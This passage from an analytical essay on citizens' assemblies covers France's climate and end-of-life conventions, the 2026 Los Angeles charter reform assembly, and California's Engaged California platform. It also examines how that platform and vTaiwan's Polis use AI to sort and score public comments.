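Members also care about what governments do with their work. Macron wanted a legislative framework on the end of life by the end of summer 2023. His government did not present a bill until April 2024, and it lapsed when he dissolved the National Assembly that June. In May 2025 the Assembly passed a new bill allowing assisted dying by 305 votes to 199 and sent it to the Senate, where opposition was stronger. Polls had shown large majorities in favor for years, so the convention may have mattered most in giving politicians cover for a decision they had avoided.

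The climate convention ended badly by comparison. Macron had promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", but he rejected three of the 149 outright and his government weakened many others. For example, members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took under four hours, but the 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half. In 2020 Gardels reported that Macron planned to put the convention's recommendations to a referendum. Macron later pursued only one vote, on adding climate protection to the constitution, and it never took place because the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording. At their last session, members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals. Some members had still found the experience life-changing, as Nakagawa and Ehsassi show, but they clearly still cared about the policy outcome.

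The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a more basic objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). Assembly members start out resembling the public, but they spend weeks learning and may change their minds. People outside the assembly cannot know whether they would have changed theirs in the same way, and they cannot vote the members out. If a government adopts the assembly's conclusions, it asks everyone else to defer blindly to the members. Lafont argues that this also leaves public opinion unchanged, so the resulting policy may lack support. She would rather use assemblies to challenge majority opinion and improve public debate.

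Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, replies that people already leave most lawmaking to representatives they barely follow. She argues that elections favor the rich and confident, while a lottery gives everyone an equal chance to serve. Lafont can answer that voters at least know what their representatives stand for and can remove them. Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren suggest a more modest role for assemblies, in which busy voters use an assembly's advice much as they would a well-informed friend's. Voters still make the decision themselves, though the advice may be wrong.

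Lafont's objection is fairly weak against Gardels's citizens' panel, because the panel informs voters and leaves the decision to them, but it is stronger against a permanent assembly with powers of its own. Some evidence from the climate convention also supports Lafont's objection. Louis-Gaëtan Giraudet and colleagues, who observed the sessions, reported in 2022 that the process had created consensus among the members but failed to win much support from the wider public.

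Ireland is the usual counterexample. Its assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a judge, spent five weekends on abortion, and 66.4 percent of voters then approved repealing the constitutional ban in a referendum. Gardels credited the assembly with persuading voters at large, but it probably did more to persuade politicians that a referendum was safe. In an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ, about three-quarters of voters said they had always known how they would vote.

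Persuading politicians is also the first difficulty that advocates mention. Participants in the reformers' discussion summarized by the Berggruen Institute thought that policymakers feared losing power and distrusted the public as much as the public distrusted them. They also worried that populists could use assemblies for illiberal ends. A third dispute concerned who should take part. Some organizers want extra seats for groups that have suffered past injustice, but this could compromise the process and let conservatives dismiss an assembly as a liberal ploy. The participants suggested, among other things, avoiding topics that would put politicians off, such as electoral reform, but reformers in Los Angeles chose a topic of this kind.

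### Los Angeles

In October 2022 a leaked recording revealed three Los Angeles council members and a labor leader making racist remarks while discussing how to redraw council districts to their advantage. The council president, Nury Martinez, resigned. Nakagawa told Owen in *Citizen Assemblies* that the institute saw a chance to interest people at City Hall in an assembly on redistricting. She thought assemblies worked especially well in times of controversy, when policymakers feel pressure to do things differently.

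That December the institute and six other groups co-hosted an online teach-in for nearly 200 people. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Rooting Out Distrust in Los Angeles with Citizens’ Assemblies*, the partners next hoped to find at least one lawmaker to sponsor an assembly and bring the idea to the council. Voters approved independent redistricting in 2024, which settled the issue Nakagawa first had in mind. But that June the council had also created a Charter Reform Commission to review the city's basic law, which gave reformers a new opening.

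Public Democracy Los Angeles, a volunteer group, ran a trial assembly in Culver City in June 2025, followed by two small ones in Los Angeles in December and January. It held the December assembly, a one-day meeting on land use, as part of a coalition called Rewrite LA. Public Democracy Los Angeles and Rewrite LA's *Land Use Decision-Making in Los Angeles* (2026) describes the coalition's central leadership as members of the volunteer group and the Berggruen Institute, and names Nakagawa as an adviser.

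The lottery for the December assembly could only partly correct for who applied. Of the 291 applicants, 79 percent had a university degree and more than 95 percent reported voting in 2024. Latinos make up nearly half of the city's adults but were only 19 percent of applicants. After the organizers weighted the draw, 41 percent of the 32 confirmed participants were Latino and 56 percent had degrees. But weighting cannot bring in people who never apply, and they may differ from applicants in ways that census categories don't capture. The voting record is also a little unreliable, since the tally for the most popular recommendation, a long-term infrastructure plan, adds up to 35 votes, three more than the number of confirmed participants.

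The main event, the Charter Civic Assembly, met over two weekends from February 28 to March 8, 2026. Organizers mailed postcards to 20,000 addresses, spread equally across the council districts, and worked with social services to reach people without an address. They drew members by lottery from those who responded. Healthy Democracy, a nonprofit, designed and coordinated the selection and the discussions. The funders included the Berggruen Institute, the Broad Foundation, the California Wellness Foundation and individual donors. The organizers had to raise $265,000, according to ASU News' *ASU empowers LA residents to join landmark charter-reform efforts* (2026).

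The delegates spent about 26 hours on the size and structure of the City Council. They heard from 17 presenters and narrowed 68 initial ideas to nine proposals, which 31 of the 35 voting delegates supported as a package. The Los Angeles City Charter Civic Assembly's *LA Charter Assembly Recommends 1st Council Expansion in a Century* (2026) gives the nine in the delegates' own words:

- a permanent civic assembly, meeting at least twice a year, that could send council decisions back for reconsideration
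- a council of 25 members instead of 15, with a presidency that rotates at random
- automatic growth of the council, so that no district exceeds 170,000 people
- a year's residence in a district before running there
- an end to the mayor's and council members' power to appoint the Ethics Commission
- an independent inspector general to lead that commission and investigate any city employee
- ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference
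- a single option for council size on the ballot, with wording that presents a larger council as more representation
- a chief operating officer and a chief financial officer whom neither the mayor nor the council appoints

The vote on the package does not show how much support each item had. The proposal on ballot wording also fits badly with Gardels's design, since the delegates asked to put an argument for their plan in what should be a neutral description.

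The Charter Reform Commission recommended 25 seats and ranked-choice voting, but Stoltze (2026) reported that it had already voted for both on February 26, two days before the assembly's delegates first met, so these recommendations cannot be credited to the assembly. Public Democracy Los Angeles' *Residents Call on City Council* (2026) counts 19 of the various assemblies' 29 recommendations as at least partly included in the commission's final report, and lists ranked-choice voting among the "key wins", but this count measures agreement more than influence. Smaller items are better evidence of influence. The commission took wording for a new preamble to the charter from one of the small assemblies, and it recommended that civic assemblies help review the charter every ten years. It did not adopt the rotating presidency or a permanent assembly to advise the council.

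The *LA Charter Reform Commission Report* (2026) recommended that the City Council put the whole package to voters. In *2026 Charter Reform Proposals*, Tso (2026), the council's chief analyst, instead recommended further study of expansion and ranked-choice voting, and noted that the commission had not estimated the cost of any of its proposals. She did support putting a long-term infrastructure plan on the November ballot, similar to the one the December assembly had made its top recommendation.

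On June 17 the council voted 12 to 0 to prepare a smaller set of amendments and sent council expansion and ranked-choice voting to a new committee. Council president Marqueece Harris-Dawson wanted more time to work out the details, and members raised concerns about cost and the balance of power with the mayor. Godfrey Plata of the LA Forward Institute, an advocacy group, complained in *Charter Reform Moves Forward, But Council Expansion On Hold Until 2028* (2026) that the city was "going in circles". A week later Los Angeles Council District 13's *LAPD accountability at the ballot box* (2026) confirmed that expansion was no longer being considered for 2026.

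The cost questions were reasonable, but council members were also deciding whether to dilute their own power, the conflict of interest that advocates of assemblies warn about most often. Rejecting the proposals may also reduce public support for the council. In a Belgian survey experiment published in 2023, Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere found that a government that ignores an assembly's advice can lose support compared with one that never asked for it. Los Angeles differs in that private groups organized the assembly, and the commission promised only to consider its advice. Even so, Tim McOsker, who chairs the new committee, told Greene (2026), in *Los Angeles charter reform died in June*, that the problem was still "distrust in government".

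On November 3, 2026, voters approved all eight measures on the city ballot, none of which enlarged the council or introduced ranked-choice voting. In *How Did L.A. End Up Voting on the City Charter Reforms?*, Greene (2026) counted about 30 significant changes bundled into six of the measures and suspected that many voters did not fully understand what they were deciding. Gardels had designed his citizens' panel for ballots like this one. A short, impartial summary by fellow residents might have helped more people than another set of proposals.

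Ten days later McOsker's committee agreed to consider expansion as early as December or January so that it could reach the November 2028 ballot, according to *LA Council Prepares for New City Charter Proposals* (2026). Nithya Raman, a committee member who had supported expansion in June and was now mayor-elect, had warned that earlier talks dragged on until it was too late. Even if the council agrees to expansion this time, voters may reject it. In 1999 they adopted a new charter but rejected two separate measures to enlarge the council, one of them to 25 seats.

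## Engaged California: AI as a tool and a subject of public deliberation, 2023 to 2026

California's state government has tried to hear from thousands of people through Engaged California, an online platform where residents describe a problem, respond to one another's ideas and suggest what the government should do. A citizens' assembly can hear from a few dozen people at a time, or a couple of hundred at much greater expense. The state's Office of Data and Innovation runs the platform, and staff use AI to help sort the comments.

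The Berggruen Institute advised on the platform but does not run it. In *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, the California Governor's Office named Carnegie California, the West Coast office of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, as the state's main partner in developing the program, and listed the institute among eight other design partners and advisers. In *Strengthening The Connective Tissue Of Democracy*, Gardels described a more prominent role for the institute, writing that it had worked with the governor's office and Carnegie for two years before the launch in early 2025.

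Joe Mathews, a fellow of the Renovating Democracy program, became an unpaid adviser to the project after the institute's leaders urged him to. In The Democracy Column's *Lessons of a Small, New Democracy Tool*, he gave much of the credit to state employees, who he thought had learned as much about digital and deliberative democracy in six months as he had in his first decade of reporting. Gardels, not Nakagawa, supplied the quotation for the Berggruen Institute's launch statement, *Engaged California*, and his views on AI are not necessarily hers.

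Gardels calls the platform a "three-way tool" that lets officials listen and respond to ordinary people between elections, lets citizens raise concerns and proposals at any time, and lets Californians from different backgrounds talk to each other and look for common ground. An opinion poll offers only part of the first function. So far the platform has done more to help officials listen than to let citizens set the agenda or deliberate with each other.

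### How vTaiwan looks for agreement

California modeled the platform on vTaiwan, which dates from 2015. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, helped create vTaiwan and later advised California. vTaiwan uses Polis, an open-source program for mapping opinions. Participants write short statements about an issue, such as whether Uber should operate in Taipei, and vote on other people's statements. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that win support across those groups. Officials can then base policy on the points of agreement.

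One measure that Polis uses multiplies together the share of each group that agrees with a statement, so it can rank statements differently from a count of total support. Suppose 900 participants belong to one group and 100 to another. If 90 percent of the large group and 20 percent of the small group agree with a statement, it has 83 percent support overall but scores only 0.18 (0.9 × 0.2). A statement with 70 percent support in both groups scores 0.49 and ranks higher. Participants therefore have a reason to write statements that their opponents could accept.

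According to Gardels, the vTaiwan algorithm also detects suspiciously similar contributions, which may come from an interest group trying to manipulate the process. That check is weaker now that a language model can phrase the same demand in thousands of ways. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that the case for AI-assisted deliberation fails if nobody can trust that the contributions reflect real people's views.

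In *A New Governing Ecosystem Is Evolving*, Gardels credits vTaiwan with deliberations on 26 national issues, more than 80 percent of which led to government action. That would be an impressive record for an advisory process, but "action" could mean anything from a new law to a minor rule change, and the figure does not show whether the government followed the participants' advice. The percentage would also be high if the government consulted mainly on matters it already planned to act on.

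### The two pilots

The state originally planned to ask Californians about social media rules for young people. After the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, it switched the topic to recovery only weeks before the launch. More than 7,000 people had signed up by the time Mathews wrote about the launch. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you* instead reports that the state invited more than 3,000 affected residents to participate. Residents left over 2,500 comments between March and August and cast 3,977 votes on policy options.

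AI helped sort the comments into themes, and participants chose their top priorities from 19 categories. Their recommendations included having the government bury power lines, improve the water supply in fire-prone areas and streamline emergency communications. State, county and city agencies then set out what they were doing or planned to do about each recommendation.

This pilot came fairly close to Gardels's idea, because residents helped set the priorities and the government responded to them. It is less clear how much the residents influenced what agencies did. Agencies rebuilding after a fire would have had to deal with power lines and water anyway, so a list of their actions cannot show which ones they took because of the residents.

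The second pilot asked state employees how to make government more efficient. Over ten weeks, 1,469 people, fewer than 1 percent of the state's more than 200,000 employees, left 2,477 comments, or about 1.7 each. The governor's office took the number of contributions in the two pilots as a sign that people "invest in the process" when they feel heard.

The California Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees* explains that the office's staff first wanted to find the most popular solutions. They told a language model to extract the problems and solutions from each comment so that they could count them. This failed because employees wrote long answers full of context and acronyms, often with several ideas in one comment.

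The researchers then read a random sample of comments themselves and drew up a list of categories, which became 10 themes and 65 subthemes. The model labeled the remaining comments, and data engineers compared its labels with the researchers'. Most comments received four or fewer subthemes, but the model sometimes assigned all 65 to a confusing comment. Staff improved the definitions and labeled the last difficult cases by hand.

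Dropping the ranking was right, but it limited what the state could learn. A list of themes can show that many employees mentioned training without showing whether they wanted more or less of it. In vTaiwan, participants vote on each other's statements so the software can find agreement, whereas here the software only sorted what people had written. The reported result was fairly vague. The office said the ideas were informing a fellowship program, a state website and several case studies.

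In November 2025, Carnegie California published *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California* (Weinberg, 2025), which drew lessons from the wildfire pilot. Weinberg praised the state for consulting people quickly, keeping a painful discussion civil and using AI to connect detailed comments to recommendations. But he argued that short written contributions are usually not enough to settle hard trade-offs. He recommended longer discussions with trained facilitators, balanced background material and a more representative group of participants. He also wanted to pay participants for their time, though an outside partner might have to do this because of limits on direct payments by the state.

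Weinberg is a scholar at Carnegie California, which helped lead the program's development. His evaluation was therefore not independent, which makes his criticisms more persuasive than his praise.

### Asking Californians about AI

On May 7, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom opened Engaged California to every Californian for the first time, for a discussion of AI. Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement* lists three main questions: how AI had affected people's jobs and workplaces, how they expected it to affect the economy, and what they thought the government should do. Staff then used AI to help explore the answers and sort them for a public report.

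The questionnaire closed on July 2, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026), and small group discussions followed. The state planned to hold these online with facilitators and to choose participants by lottery from respondents who wanted to take part. It wanted the groups to reflect California's workforce. Public Democracy Los Angeles, the volunteer group that had run the city's trial assemblies, helped with the project.

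This design addressed two of Weinberg's criticisms by adding live discussion and a lottery. The background material was more basic. Engaged California's *Participation* contains a civility pledge and a glossary of terms such as automation and worker surveillance, with a warning that a language model "can sound confident even when it's wrong". A glossary helps people understand each other, but they would also need to hear the best arguments for and against particular policies.

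More than 2,700 people took part, according to Engaged California's *What we heard*. Newsom announced the results on October 13. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) reports that participants most strongly supported holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. One participant suggested testing models for bias before release, and another wanted companies to "open up their black box".

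The state asked mainly about work and the economy, but none of these themes is specifically about jobs. Participants may have cared more about other things, or the people and software sorting their answers may have grouped them in a way that obscured worries about work. The themes are also easy to support in general terms. Legislators would find it more useful to know how much legal liability people want companies to face, or whether they would give up a local data center and the tax revenue it brings.

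In his executive order of May 21, meant to prepare the state for job disruption, Newsom told departments to use the findings "to the extent practicable". The California Governor's Office (2026) promised that the results would help inform all work under the order. Officials therefore have a reason to read the findings, but they can still decide that acting on them is impractical.

In November the state released recommendations for independent oversight of AI companies, enforceable safety standards and emergency powers to shut down dangerous models. These fit two of the public's three themes, but Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) explains that they came from a separate executive order in September. State agencies and independent experts worked on them, so the overlap is weak evidence that Engaged California influenced them.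 Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027.

### A permanent program with conditions

Mathews had worried that the platform depended too much on Newsom. A law Newsom signed on September 19, 2026 partly solves this by making Engaged California a permanent program from January 2027. The California Assembly's spring analysis of the bill, *AB 2103* (2026), recorded no opposition.

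The law does less to let citizens raise their own concerns. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2103* (2026), only the speaker of the Assembly, the leader of the Senate or the secretary of government operations can choose a topic. Even then, the office has to hold a deliberation only if the legislature provides money for the program, another state body pays, or the governor has declared an emergency. The office must maintain the platform, but it could go unused for years.

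Outside organizations can help pay for the program, but donors may not choose topics or join the deliberations. This rule would apply to the Berggruen Institute if it gave money. It sensibly protects against donors buying influence over the agenda, though it does not prevent an organization from advising on the design without paying.

Gardels wrote in 2025 that agencies would be "obliged to respond in a timely manner", ideally with action within two months. The law sets no such deadline, but it requires the office to report each year on whether agencies carried out earlier recommendations and whether doing so helped. Barcelona's Decidim platform, which Gardels also describes, has a stronger rule, requiring city officials to accept, amend or reject the recommendations from its deliberations and explain why.

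In *Government 'With' The People*, Gardels warned that participation without results would look like a "performative ploy" and leave people more cynical. He pointed to the Paris Citizens' Assembly, whose members worked with politicians and civil servants on a bill that the city council then passed. But the case for giving Engaged California's recommendations that much weight is fairly weak while its participants are largely self-selected. A duty to respond to the recommendations, as in Barcelona, would be easier to justify because elected officials would still make the decision.

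### Who takes part and who summarizes

About 39 million people live in California, so fewer than one in 14,000 took part in the AI round. A small sample can represent a large population if everyone has a known chance of selection, but these participants had to hear about the questionnaire and decide to answer it. The later lottery drew only from people who had answered it, so it had the same weakness as the lottery for the December assembly in Los Angeles.

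The state's best answer is that conventional public comment is also open to whoever turns up, and often favors people with time and connections. A dashboard that shows staff which regions and industries are missing can help them direct outreach. Engaged California may therefore improve on a hearing, but officials should not treat its results as a measure of what most Californians want.

The summaries could also lose objections that few people raise. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, of which 200 concern its effect on one immigrant neighborhood. A summary that folded these into "community impact" or left them out would still describe most of the comments accurately, but it would lose a serious objection from the people most affected. Weinberg also warns that AI summaries can exaggerate agreement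 and favor the way speakers of the majority language describe an issue.

Engaged California's human checks address some of this, and the state has released its raw data so that outsiders can repeat the analysis. This is a strength, but few residents have the time or skill to do it. Weinberg suggests showing participants how the system classified their comments and letting them report mistakes. He would also bar AI tools that preserve fewer dissenting views than human summarizers do, which would replace a vague promise of fairness with a standard researchers could test.

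He also worries that a few AI laboratories and civic technology companies control much of the infrastructure. They can change their software or raise prices, and their design choices affect which comments people see. The conflict of interest is greater when AI is the subject, because a company's model could end up summarizing public demands to regulate that company. California records its prompts and model versions, which makes the work easier to check, but reviewers cannot learn everything that shaped a model's answer from its prompt. Publicly controlled tools would reduce the state's dependence on these companies, but the state would need skilled staff to maintain them.

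### Whether better listening is enough

Some political scientists argue, more fundamentally, that reformers interested in AI focus too much on lotteries and deliberation, as if democracy consisted of individuals reasoning together with no interests to defend. People form many of their views through families, churches, unions, parties and movements. These groups compete for power, but they also expect to meet again, which gives them a reason to compromise and accept defeat. A temporary panel might find a better policy without creating a group that will fight for it or maintain the bargain.

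David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes how Americans designed an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors, scientists, patients and donor families disagreed about what was fair and took a decade to reach a compromise that most could accept. They had strong interests in the result and had to keep dealing with each other. An online consultation could have collected their opinions in a few weeks, but probably would not have built the relationships that made the compromise last.

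This is a serious problem for Engaged California. Someone who only comments on AI has little power if the government ignores the report, whereas a union can call its members, negotiate or campaign against a legislator. The Berggruen Institute itself partly blamed democracy's problems on the decline of unions and churches, and a state website does little to replace them.

But organized groups also leave people out. A freelance translator who is losing work to AI may have no union, and the groups that do have lobbyists may not share her interests. Deliberation can include such people in debates that would otherwise happen without them. It works best as an addition to organized politics, which is how the law presents Engaged California.

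In 2026 *Noema*, the institute's own magazine, published another criticism, Wichers's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, which questions the assumption that political conflict would become manageable if governments listened better. Wichers argues that listening is itself a way of exercising power, because somebody has to decide whose voice counts, how to interpret it and what qualifies as agreement. Polis lets anyone contribute, but its algorithm then highlights views that different groups share and makes more divisive ones less visible.

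Under this scoring method, if everyone in a small group supports a demand but only 5 percent of the large group does, the demand scores 0.05, however important it is to the people making it. Many rights that majorities now accept began as demands of this kind. A system that rewards broad agreement could make it harder for a minority to put an uncomfortable question before everyone else.

Wichers describes a different use of AI by Team Mirai, a new Japanese party. Its chatbot answered more than 38,000 questions from voters and collected over 6,000 suggestions. It helped the party find a significant minority who doubted the consumption tax cuts other parties were promising. Team Mirai took their side and won 11 seats, with almost 7 percent of the vote. AI helped the party offer voters a clearer choice, which they could accept or reject at an election.

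Polis records disagreement, and its map can show exactly where groups divide. The problem is partly what governments choose to publish. California's stated goal for the AI round was to find "areas of agreement", but legislators also need to know where participants still disagree. A report could set out the main disputes beside the shared priorities, with each side's reasons and estimated support among participants. On AI and work, for example, it could separate people who want the state to slow automation from those who would rather have help finding new jobs.
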